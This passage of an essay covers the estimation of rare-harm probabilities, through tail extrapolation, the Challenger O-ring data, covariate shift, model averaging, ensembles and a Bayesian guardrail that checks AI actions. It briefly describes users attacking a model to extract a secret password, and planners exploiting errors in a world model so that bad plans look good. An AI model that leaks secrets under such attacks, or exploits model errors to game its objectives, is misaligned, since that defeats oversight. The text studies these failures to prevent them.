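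If common prompts carry little information about rare ones, no forecaster can predict the rare ones from the common ones alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model itself so that its worst scores fall near the line. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. But the training data included the rare kind of attack, and they tested the method only on the kinds of task used in training.

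### Two kinds of storm

A trustworthy extrapolation needs stable conditions and enough exceedances to estimate the shape of the tail. Coles stresses that a 1,000-year return level is meaningful only if the underlying process doesn't change. The days need not be independent. Coles shows that the same family of limits usually still applies when extremes cluster, although clustering makes the approximation less accurate. Clusters may still have mattered at Maiquetía, where the rain lasted from December 14 to 16. *A case study of a "Dragon-King"* (2012) attributes the failure of standard models partly to how they treat clusters, and explains the data with a mixture of rainfall types that varies with the season.

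A mixture can produce a heavy tail even if none of its parts has one. In an example from Allen and colleagues, each outcome has an exponential tail, but its decay rate varies from case to case according to a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance γ. The overall distribution is then exactly generalised Pareto with shape γ. The shape therefore depends partly on how much conditions varied while the data were gathered, and it will change if they start to vary more.

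The most dangerous mixture is one that the record doesn't show. Suppose that ordinary storms push the barrier's load past 100 tonnes once a year, with exponential excesses averaging 10 tonnes. A second type of storm does so only once in 200 years, but its excesses average 50 tonnes. The yearly rate of loads more than y tonnes past the threshold is

e^(−y/10) + 0.005 e^(−y/50).

There is a 78% chance that a 50-year record contains no storm of the second type. In that case, the engineers would see about 50 excesses that come from an exponential distribution, and their diagnostic plots would probably look good. They would estimate the 10,000-year load at about 192 tonnes, but a load that large occurs about once in 1,100 years, and the true 10,000-year load is 296 tonnes.

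This is consistent with the limit theorem, because the mixture does have a generalised Pareto tail far enough out, with shape 0 and a scale of 50 tonnes. But the second type becomes the more common cause only above 166 tonnes, which the load exceeds about once in 375 years. The theorem describes the tail beyond that point, but the engineers fitted the part below it. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues point out that only a mathematical assumption about how the tail connects to the observed data can exclude a component like this.

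Recorded data can also fail to show whether a physical limit exists. When Sisson and colleagues cut off the GEV distribution for San Juan at a maximum possible rainfall and fitted it again, the best-fitting shape parameter stayed at 0.24. They recommend the truncated model only when the limit is firmly known. Leaving out a real limit usually means building more strongly than necessary, which wastes money but is safe.

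The opposite mistake can happen if an upstream reservoir absorbs every flood until it is full. In years when it never fills, the loads on the barrier might have a scale of 10 tonnes and a shape of −0.2, which puts their upper limit at 150 tonnes. A model fitted to those years would give zero probability to any larger load, including the load when the reservoir overflows.

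## Conditions that the data never covered

The load on the flood barrier depends on the state of the reservoir, but the reservoir never filled during the period of record, so the data cover only some of its possible states. Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the conditions in the data and the conditions in use. Their standard correction for it fails when a condition is missing from the data altogether.

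### Reweighting the record

Let x stand for the conditions and ℓ(x) for a model's average error under them. If p_data(x) is the density of conditions in the data and p_use(x) the density in use, the average error in use is

R_use = ∫ ℓ(x) p_use(x) dx = ∫ ℓ(x) w(x) p_data(x) dx, where w(x) = p_use(x) / p_data(x).

The second integral is an average over the data in which each case has weight w(x). An analyst can therefore estimate the error in use by weighting the errors on held-out data, if the same conditions lead to the same distribution of outcomes in both settings. *Stratified Learning* (2021) describes a version for cross-validation that in theory gives an almost unbiased estimate.

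Suppose a model of the barrier's gates is wrong on 1% of days with open water and on 20% of days with ice. Ten of the 1,000 recorded days had ice, so the average error is about 1.2%. The engineers want to use the model at a colder site, where half the days have ice. To estimate its error there, they give each icy day a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50 and each other day a weight of about 0.5, and the weighted error is 10.5%.

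The correction works, but half the total weight falls on ten days. By a common rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted days give about as much information as 40 unweighted ones. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a compromise that raises the weights to a power below one, which makes the estimate steadier but corrects less of the shift.

If none of the recorded days had ice, the weight for an icy day would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) rules this out by requiring that all conditions that can occur in use have a density in the data above some positive floor. Without such a floor, plain weighting doesn't apply, and even unlimited data may not lead to the right answer unless the analyst makes further assumptions. Many methods assume the problem doesn't occur. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation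 and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing work assumes the weights are either bounded or known exactly.

It is still possible to bound the error. If a share π of the time in use falls outside the recorded conditions, the error there could be anything from 0 to 1. With R for the error under the recorded conditions, weighted as above,

(1 − π)R ≤ R_use ≤ (1 − π)R + π.

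For the icy site, with R at 1% and π at one half, the error is between 0.5% and 50.5%, and the 1,000 days fit both ends of that range equally well. A proof without assumptions about unrecorded conditions could show that the error meets a limit of 1 in 500 only if those conditions occurred less than 0.2% of the time.

### Twenty-three launches and a cold morning

The space shuttle Challenger exploded less than two minutes after launch on January 28, 1986, because hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, with six primary O-rings on each flight. The 23 earlier flights with data had all launched at between 53°F and 81°F, but the forecast for this launch was 31°F.

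| Temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage | Damaged rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 5 of 24 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 | 2 of 60 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 | 2 of 54 |

Engineers and managers debated the forecast by telephone the night before the launch. According to an account by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*, the participants had a plot of only the seven flights with damage. The two flights with the most rings damaged had launched at 53°F and 75°F, so the plot seemed to show no effect of temperature. The 16 undamaged flights, which the plot left out, had all launched at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 1 in 253.

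The usual model for such data is logistic regression, which makes the logarithm of the odds of damage a straight-line function of temperature. Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, fits

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 t,

where p is the probability of damage to a ring and t the temperature in °F. The model passes three tests of fit, although Simonoff warns that they aren't very reliable with so few rings per flight. It puts the probability of damage at 26% per ring at 53°F and 82% at 31°F. When Simonoff drops one unusual flight, the figure for 31°F rises to 96%. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data*, a course page from the University of Toronto, gets 99% from another textbook's version of the data. The uncertainty within the model is large too. Simonoff's output for all 23 flights implies a 95% confidence interval at 31°F that runs from 16% to 99%.

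Damage to a ring didn't always lead to disaster. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that a catastrophic joint failure had a probability of at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. They expressed their uncertainty about the 31°F estimate as a distribution with a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%.

The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, in *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, split the failure into four steps. It estimated a 95% chance that the primary ring in a given joint would erode at 31°F, with a 90% interval from 50% to 100%. It put the chance that gas would then blow past the ring at 29%, based on 24 cases, and the chance that the backup ring would then erode too at 29%, based on 7 cases. All of these cases were at warmer temperatures. The committee applied the two figures at 31°F because it had found no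 significant effect of temperature, but with so few cases this is weak evidence that temperature had no effect. The last step was the failure of an eroded backup ring. No such failure had been recorded, so the committee left its probability open. If it was 25%, the 90% interval for the probability of a joint failing during the mission ran from about 1% to 12%.

None of these analyses could test the shape of the curve below 53°F. Another model could match Simonoff's from 53°F upwards but stay flat below that temperature. Like the two barrier tails, the two curves agree on every recorded case, but at 31°F the flat curve gives a risk of 26% per ring instead of 82%. The difference hardly matters for the decision here, because even the flat model gives an 84% chance of damage to at least one of the six rings, while only 30% of earlier flights had any damage.

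The data contained a warning because the trend was already visible at the cold end of the record. Without the four coldest flights, the remaining 19 would have shown no such trend. The damaged rings among them had flown at an average of 72.5°F, and the average for all 19 flights was 72.1°F. In a logistic curve fitted to those flights, the risk rises slightly with temperature and is less than 3.5% per ring at 31°F.

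Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the extrapolation to 31°F enormous and consider logistic regression inherently deficient for it. In their model, experts judge how strongly temperature matters, and the output is a separate probability of damage for each strength. This is less convenient than one number, but it makes clear that the answer at 31°F depends on judgment. The engineers had physical grounds for concern, since cold rubber is harder and takes longer to seal. Some participants in the call recommended waiting until the temperature rose above 53°F, which required no estimate for 31°F.

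### Two models with perfect scores

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in large learned models. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The two O-ring curves are a small example.

Models that score almost the same on the next step of a task can still differ greatly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. Nearly 100% of each model's predicted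 turns were legal, and 97% of the complete routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one and let the model continue from there.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, model trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, model trained on random walks |
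|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The first model's training data contained only shortest routes, so it included no rides in which a taxi went off course and recovered. The random walks included many such rides. A held-out set of shortest routes would have the same gap, so making it larger wouldn't have exposed the weakness.

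Predicting a legal next step can also require very little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop disks until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the second model's routes. The reconstruction included streets with impossible orientations, and they concluded that the model was far from recovering the real map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's internal activity and found that it does contain an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current intersection from this activity at least 90% of the time. When they edited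 the activity to represent a different intersection, the model usually chose the right move from there.

The model makes errors when it misidentifies the taxi's position on its map. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap, so a wrong position can dominate when the signal for the true one is weak. This happens especially when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of all states in ordinary rides but 5.4% in a stress test with more distant destinations. The reweighting formula would therefore give each of them a weight of about 54. Artificially strengthening the signal for the true position raised the model's success rate on a severe detour test from 63% to 72%.

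These findings change the conclusion about the random-walk model only. For the model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify just 12.7% of intersections, and its success rate on the severe detour test was zero. They consider the training data the most important influence on how well these models represent the city. Even an accurate map did not guarantee legal moves in conditions that the training data rarely covered.

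### When a planner chooses the conditions

Weather and detours come from outside the system, but a planner partly chooses the conditions it will face, because it searches for the actions that a model predicts will have the best results. Suppose operators have always taken at least an hour to close the barrier's gates, and faster closing went with lower loads within that record. A model may continue the trend and predict the lowest load for a one-minute closing. A planner that relies on the model will then close the gates in one minute and may cause a surge that no operator ever caused.

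Searching for the best plan favours errors that make a plan look good. Suppose 1,000 candidate controllers all have a true failure risk of 1 in 1,000, and the model's estimates scatter around that value, typically by a factor of about three, and are as likely to be too high as too low. The estimate for a randomly chosen controller will usually be tolerable. But the lowest estimate will be about 1 in 40,000, which understates that controller's risk by a factor of about 40. The effect is worse if the errors are largest where data are scarce, because the selected controller will then tend to come from those regions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls this problem model exploitation and describes it as a central concern when a system learns from imagined experience. It adds that a model with good prediction scores isn't necessarily the most useful one for learning a policy.

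A result called the simulation lemma limits how much damage a model's errors can do. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any event at the next step. The model and the world can then be simulated side by side so that they agree at each step with probability at least 1 − δ. Over H steps they agree throughout with probability at least (1 − δ)^H, so for any policy

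|P_model(harm) − P_world(harm)| ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^H ≤ Hδ.

A controller that acts once an hour takes 8,760 steps a year. To guarantee that the model's yearly probability of an overload is within 1 in 1,000 of the truth, δ, the model's largest error over all states, would have to be below about 1 in 9 million. Held-out data can't establish this because they only measure the average error over recorded states. If the model could be completely wrong in even one unrecorded state, δ could be 1, and the bound would be useless.

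The error in total reward can grow with the square of the number of steps, since an early mistake affects everything after it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when such errors reverse the ranking of two policies, so that one earns more reward in the model and the other earns more in reality. The paper proves that some pair is reversed whenever the set of policies is rich enough, unless the model ranks every pair correctly or all policies earn equal reward in the model or in reality. This is because, if the small changes that improve a policy in the model differ from those that improve it in reality, some change will raise reward in the model and lower it in reality.

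Such a reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before a reversal could exceed a chosen tolerance. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a tolerance of one unit of reward and a δ of 1%, this safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting δ to 0.01% extends it to only 101 steps.

Short horizons seem to help. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a planner on the simulated task Acrobot Swingup and found little difference between predicted and actual rewards over 30 episodes. It suggests this is because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. The result is encouraging evidence about average performance, but we can learn almost nothing about rare harms from 30 episodes on one task.

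Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from a fixed dataset, have developed a more cautious approach. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a method called MOReL, which changes the model so that highly uncertain transitions lead to a state the system can never leave. If that state counts as a bad outcome, plans that stay near the data tend to score better. A safety proof could similarly count every departure from recorded conditions as harm. The calculated risk would then be an upper bound on the true risk, apart from any error within the recorded conditions. The engineers who wanted to wait for 53°F applied much the same rule.

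This pessimism rules out good actions that nobody has tried, and it works only if the controller can reliably recognise unfamiliar conditions. Several models fitted to the same data may agree about an unrecorded state because they share the same wrong assumption, and the controller can't recognise a condition as unfamiliar if nobody measured it. A pessimistic controller can avoid untried actions, such as closing the gates in one minute, but it can't prevent unfamiliar conditions that it doesn't cause, such as ice on the river.

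*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) adds information from people instead. People compare sequences of events generated by a model, and training then makes the more plausible ones more likely under the model. A simple version needed impractically many comparisons. RENEW concentrates on cases where the model is most uncertain, and it reduced exploitation in several simulated environments with fewer comparisons. The method relies on people's ability to spot glaring violations of physics. They could probably reject a river that flows uphill, but they couldn't tell by looking whether a surge has a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

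### Holding out whole regimes

Leaving out whole groups or periods makes cross-validation harder to pass, because a single left-out case usually has close neighbours in the data used for fitting. Blocked cross-validation leaves out whole stretches of time or space, and leave-one-group-out cross-validation leaves out a whole group, such as a city, hospital or river. Leave-future-out cross-validation fits the model to data up to some date and scores its predictions against later data.

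If an analyst leaves out the four coldest shuttle flights as a block, the model fitted to the other 19 predicts fewer than one damaged ring among the 24 on the cold flights, but there were five. If the model were right and damage to each ring were independent, the chance of five or more would be below 1 in 500. The test would correctly reject the claim that experience on warm days carries over to cold ones, which leaving out one warm flight at a time would not have tested.

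A model that passed would have shown that it could extrapolate from 66°F down to 53°F. The launch required extrapolating another 22 degrees, to 31°F, where a different failure might begin. Leave-future-out tests have a similar limit. They are good at detecting gradual drift and can show how well a model predicted through past changes, but if the reservoir has never overflowed, none of the years they test on will include an overflow.

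The number of regimes also matters much more than the number of cases within them. If a model is tested in ten cities chosen at random from all the places where people might use it, and passes in every one, the 95% upper limit on the share of places where it would fail is about 26%. A million more observations from the same ten cities would not lower that limit. Showing that the model fails in fewer than 1% of places would take about 300 cities without a failure. These calculations assume random sampling, but developers usually start in places where they expect their systems to work.

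## Averaging models when none of them is true

Engineers who can't tell which of several models is right can average their forecasts. Economists and climate scientists often do this, because picking one model hides how much the answer depends on the choice. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, cites an analysis of capital punishment in which the estimated number of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9, depending on the modelling assumptions.

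A specification that caps the probability of harm needs an average of this kind, such as Ord and colleagues' formula for a safety argument that may be flawed. But the result depends on the weights, which the two main statistical methods set according to how well the models predict recorded data.

### Closed, complete and open problems

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, distinguish three settings, where M is the set of candidate models. In the M-closed setting, one of the candidates is the process that produced the data, but nobody knows which. In the M-complete setting, the true process is not among the candidates, but the analyst has a model of it that is too unwieldy to use. In the M-open setting, the true process is not among the candidates and nobody can write it down. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation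 of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, define "M-open" more narrowly, as problems in which nobody can even conceive of a true model.

Guessing which of two known coins produced a series of tosses is an M-closed problem. The flood barrier problem would be M-complete if the engineers fully trusted a detailed simulation of the river but used simple formulas because the simulation took months to run. It is actually M-open, because the loads depend on weather, upstream dams and the people who operate them, and no one can write down the true distribution of these factors. The same is true of almost any world model that includes people or weather.

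### How the weights collapse

Bayesian model averaging treats the identity of the true model as one more unknown. If Δ is the quantity to forecast, y the data and M_k the k-th candidate, the forecast is

p(Δ | y) = Σ p(Δ | M_k, y) p(M_k | y),

and each weight p(M_k | y) is proportional to the candidate's prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. If the problem is M-closed and the priors are right, no other forecast has a better expected log score.

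Averaging also has a guarantee that holds even when no candidate is true. With eight candidates and equal priors, the average assigns the whole record at least an eighth of the probability that any single candidate assigns it. Its total log score therefore can't fall more than ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, below the best candidate's, however long the record gets. This makes averaging a safe way to forecast more data of the same kind.

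When no candidate is true, averaging still eventually gives all the weight to the candidate nearest the truth in KL divergence. For two models A and B with no parameters left to fit, each observation y_i adds ln [p_A(y_i)/p_B(y_i)] to the log odds for A. In the long run, the average addition is B's KL divergence from the truth minus A's. If A is even slightly closer, the log odds grow in proportion to the number of observations, so the odds grow exponentially.

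Suppose that A and B have the lighter and heavier tails from the earlier example and the same probability of passing the threshold, but A describes ordinary loads better by 0.05 nats per observation. This advantage is small, about what a normal model loses when its centre is off by a third of a standard deviation. Over 1,000 observations it typically adds up to 50 nats, which multiplies the odds for A by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. The averaged probability of a load that destroys the barrier is then A's figure, 4.5 in 100 million per trial, even if B has the right tail and the true figure is 2.8 in 100,000. Each load ten units past the threshold would destroy the barrier and multiply the odds for B by about 100, so it would take about eleven such loads to bring the odds back to even.

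If none of the 1,000 loads passed the threshold, they have settled the weights almost completely without testing either tail.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the collapse with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. Their eight candidates are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. The expected log score per observation is 0.08 nats below that of the true distribution for the nearest candidate, with mean 3, and 0.18 nats below for the next nearest, with mean 4. After 200 observations the expected gap between these two candidates is 20 nats, so Bayesian averaging gives nearly all the weight to the model with mean 3. That model puts the probability of a value above 7 at about 3 in 100,000, but the true probability is about 16 in 100,000.

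The weights can also depend on choices that barely affect any model's forecasts. Suppose the data show that a parameter lies between −1 and 1. Normal priors with standard deviations of 10 and 1,000 will give practically the same estimate, but the wider prior makes the model's posterior probability about 100 times smaller. Steel notes that this sensitivity does not disappear as the sample grows. Listing the mean-4 candidate twice also roughly doubles its combined weight while that weight is small.

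### Stacking

Stacking chooses weights by scoring the mixture instead of the separate models. Each candidate predicts every observation from the others, as in leave-one-out cross-validation, and the analyst looks for non-negative weights w_k that add up to one and maximise

(1/n) Σ_i ln [Σ_k w_k p(y_i | y_−i, M_k)].

Stacking can give weight to a candidate that predicts some observations much better than the others do, even if its own average score is worse. With plenty of data from the normal distribution above, stacking gives about 62% of the weight to the model with mean 3 and 38% to the one with mean 4. The resulting probability of a value above 7 is about 53 in 100,000, which is three times too high, whereas the probability from Bayesian averaging was five times too low. Stacking overestimates the probability in this case because one of the two nearest candidates has too high a mean.

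There are good reasons to prefer stacking for ordinary forecasting. Le and Clarke prove that in M-complete problems, under certain conditions, the leave-one-out score approaches the expected score on a new observation, so the stacked forecast is close to the best available combination. Yao and colleagues simulated a problem with 15 relevant variables and 15 candidate models that each used only one variable. Stacking predicted better than Bayesian averaging or choosing a single model, seemingly even with little data. Adding duplicate models also doesn't change the stacked forecast.

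But the new observation in Le and Clarke's theorem comes from the same source as the old ones, and the weights still depend only on scores for recorded values. The original two barrier tails give identical predictions below the threshold. If none of the 1,000 loads exceeds it, every choice of weights gets the same score, so stacking cannot determine the weights.

Stacking can do worse if one load passes the threshold. If the excess is one unit, the lighter-tailed model gives it a density of 0.37 and the heavier-tailed one gives it 0.30. The other 999 terms are the same for any weights, so the score is highest with all the weight on the lighter tail. Bayesian averaging would have changed the odds by a factor of only 1.24. Even if the heavier tail is true, stacking has a 78% chance of giving it no weight after a single exceedance. Yao and colleagues warn that the weights can be unstable in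 small samples and suggest stronger priors on them when there are many candidate models. A prior would make the weights less extreme here too, but it would also largely determine the weight on the heavy tail.

*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) extends stacking by letting the weights vary with conditions. It gives the example of an event whose probability, x, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One model always forecasts 50% and another forecasts √x. The second has the better average log score, −0.58 against −0.69, but the first is better whenever x is between about 0.25 and 0.67. Hierarchical stacking estimates where each model does well, and where data are scarce it pulls the weights towards their overall average. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) uses the method to combine estimates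 of the masses and radii of stars.

Yao, Pirš and colleagues call the method immune to changes in how often different conditions occur. But like reweighting, it requires that every condition that arises in use could also have appeared in the data. If the engineers have never recorded a day with ice, the weights for icy days come from the prior and from how the models did on other days.

### Programs written by a language model

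Building many candidate models used to take a lot of expert time, which limited the number available to average. A language model can now write hundreds from a description of the problem. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested both ways of weighting models written this way in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*.

The researchers predicted the expected yearly losses of US counties from wildfires, inland floods or hurricanes. For each hazard, a language model wrote 250 candidate probabilistic programs from a text description, without seeing the data. The researchers removed duplicates and programs that didn't run, fitted the rest to 20 counties and tested the combined forecasts on 10 others. Their version of stacking penalizes moving away from the Bayesian weights.

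| Hazard | Weights, Bayesian averaging | Weights, stacking | Held-out log score, averaging | Held-out log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 on program 139 | 0.759 on program 1, 0.238 on 65, 0.003 on 129 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 on program 24 | 0.588 on program 24, 0.412 on 13 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 on program 83 | 0.666 on program 138, 0.334 on 83 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

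For hurricanes, Bayesian averaging gave all its weight to a program that stacking left out, yet the two mixtures' scores differ by only 0.016 nats. An insurer who needed the probability of a hurricane loss larger than any of the 20 in the training data would therefore have two candidate answers and no useful evidence for choosing between them.

Two forecasts can have equal scores and both be poor. The losses were measured in millions of dollars, so a forecast that spread its probability evenly between zero and a trillion dollars would score −13.8 per county, or −138 for ten. If the reported scores are log densities on that scale, both flood forecasts and both wildfire forecasts did worse than that. The most likely reason is that the programs gave almost no probability to the losses that occurred in some of the held-out counties.

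Bhide and colleagues say that their experiments don't show that the weights capture the true uncertainty, and that the mixture depends on the quality and diversity of the programs. Stacking did avoid the false certainty of a weight of 1.000. But 20 counties provide very little data for weighting up to 250 programs, and all the programs for a hazard came from one language model and one description. If that model tends to choose distributions with tails that are too light, generating more programs with it may not help.

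### Disagreement as a warning

Averaging several models also shows how much they disagree, which machine-learning researchers often use as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. The usual method is a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks that share a design but start from different random values and see the training data in different orders. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) cites evidence that such networks agree on familiar inputs and diverge on unfamiliar ones. An ensemble therefore provides a warning that a single network does not.

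Surprisingly, a more thorough Bayesian average can do worse on unfamiliar inputs than a single network. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes one such average, an image classifier that was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained network on normal test images. On heavily pixelated images, it was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the conventional network.

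Izmailov and colleagues illustrate the problem using images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to it never affect a prediction during training, and their posterior is the same as their prior. The barrier's tail shape stayed at its prior for the same reason. The Bayesian average therefore uses random values for these weights, which does no harm until noise makes the corner pixels nonzero. Conventional training shrinks unused weights towards zero, so the corners have little effect on the network's predictions. This is right for digits, but it would be wrong if the corner pixels carried information. Izmailov and colleagues proposed priors that keep such weights small, and they found that an ensemble of ten conventionally trained networks usually performed better on corrupted images than the Bayesian average.

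Ensembles have a different weakness, which is the error that all their members share. Each member also has an error of its own. *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing* (2026) gives the standard result that if errors are independent and average zero, the typical error of the mean of N forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared error, and the members' disagreement doesn't reveal it.

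If the shared and individual parts of each forecast's error both have a typical size of 1, the average of ten forecasts will be off by about √(1 + 1/10), or 1.05. Someone judging the error from the spread of the ten forecasts would expect about 1/√10, or 0.32. With 1,000 forecasts, they would expect about 0.03, but the actual error would still be about 1. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that closely correlated ensemble members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when they are all wrong.

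In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) measured how badly this can mislead a robot. They trained three networks to predict how a simulated T-shaped block moves when a robot pushes it. All three used the same pretrained network to process images. Under normal conditions, disagreement among the networks was a fair guide to which one-step predictions would be wrong, and its rank correlation with the physical error was 0.56. When the networks predicted further ahead from their own earlier predictions, as a planner does, the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step.

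The researchers then made the floor slippery in the middle of a run. Prediction error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A lighting change, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

The training data help to explain this. They contained only one level of friction, and the block moved only while the robot was touching it, so the current image and the robot's action were nearly enough to predict the next image. Learning how a block slides would have improved the networks' predictions very little during training. When Khan and Šiljak removed all signs of motion from the earlier images, the errors on the slippery floor barely changed. All three networks were failing to use the same evidence, so the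 researchers don't expect a more varied ensemble of the same kind to fix the problem. They tested only one task and trained their networks for about 5% as many steps as the original model, but the fully trained original didn't use the motion either.

One common measure of disagreement, the information that a prediction carries about which member made it, also has a ceiling. It can't exceed the logarithm of the number of members, so for five networks it is at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats, however strange the input. *Position* (2026) argues that, partly because of this ceiling, such measures can't reliably separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds that uncertainty about a model's parameters becomes less useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs as more ordinary data arrive. The posterior narrows, much as the weights collapse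 in Bayesian averaging, even though those inputs are as unfamiliar as before.

### Climate models and their relatives

Climate scientists can compare models built by separate institutions. These models should share fewer errors than copies of one network. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five physics-based models of the atmosphere with five AI models. The AI models have different designs, but all were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

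For monthly temperatures over land, the variance between the AI models was 0.73 K², against 2.18 K² for the physics-based ones. The AI models also had milder extremes, with the hottest 1% of months starting at a temperature more than 1 K lower than in the physics-based models. Compared with ERA5, the AI ensemble's range of temperatures was too narrow and the physics-based ensemble's was too wide. The physics-based models had larger miscalibration and biases, so their greater disagreement doesn't make them better. But it does mean that agreement among the AI models is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent models would be, because some of it comes from learning from the same data.

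Disagreement between the AI models gave some warning when the researchers raised all sea surface temperatures by 2 K. The variance between the models nearly doubled to 1.42 K². However, leaving out individual models and resampling the years gave estimates as low as 0.78 K², so much of the increase may come from a single model. The models predicted too little warming overall, and two predicted cooling over much of the land. Disagreement may have risen only because sea temperature is a direct input to the models, unlike friction in the robot experiment.

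Physics-based models also share code. Kuma and colleagues traced the code ancestry of 167 climate models from 38 centres and grouped them into 14 families. According to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), the three largest families make up about 70% of the most recent large international ensemble. Brands, in *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation*, found that models with similar atmospheric components often make similar errors. A simple average over such an ensemble gives more weight to families whose code more centres have copied.

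Climate scientists could give less weight to closely related models in an ensemble, but they would still have to decide how much less. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as finding that no universal, robust method exists for weighting such an ensemble.

### Adding a model that differs where it matters

Averaging helps most when the candidate models have different errors. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) recommends it for models that do well on different parts of the data, and Le and Clarke develop an older suggestion to make the candidates as different as possible. For a safety case, the useful differences are in how the models treat the events that cause harm. Engineers would learn little about an overflowing reservoir from twenty variations on the formula for ordinary loads.

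Suppose they build two models that agree about every year in which the reservoir doesn't overflow, and also agree that it overflows once in 100 years. In the first model an overflow overloads the barrier 1% of the time, and in the second it always does. Leaving aside other causes, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 in the first and 1 in 100 in the second. If w is the weight on the second, the average risk is

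(1 − w)/10,000 + w/100,

which meets the limit of 1 in 500 only if w is below about 19%.

This is more useful than a single model because it shows the engineers which question the result depends on. It also keeps them from dropping the second model, which predicts ordinary loads as well as the first. But a record with no overflow can't determine w, so the engineers have to defend a weight below 19% on other grounds, such as tests on a scale model of the barrier. If they can't defend any particular weight, they can design for the second model alone.

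## Using the worst plausible theory in place of the average

Engineers who can't defend a weight for the more dangerous of two models can plan for that model alone. With many models, they need a rule for which ones to take seriously, because someone can always invent a theory in which any action ends in disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a rule for a guardrail, a program that checks each action before an AI system takes it. The guardrail keeps every theory with enough posterior weight, finds the one that predicts the most harm from the proposed action, and rejects the action if that prediction is above a limit.

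*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes a committee whose members' theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the right member predicts, but the committee's highest estimate of the danger can't be lower than the right member's. Bengio contrasts this approach with testing before release, which amounts to spot checks on special cases.

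### Which theories stay in the set

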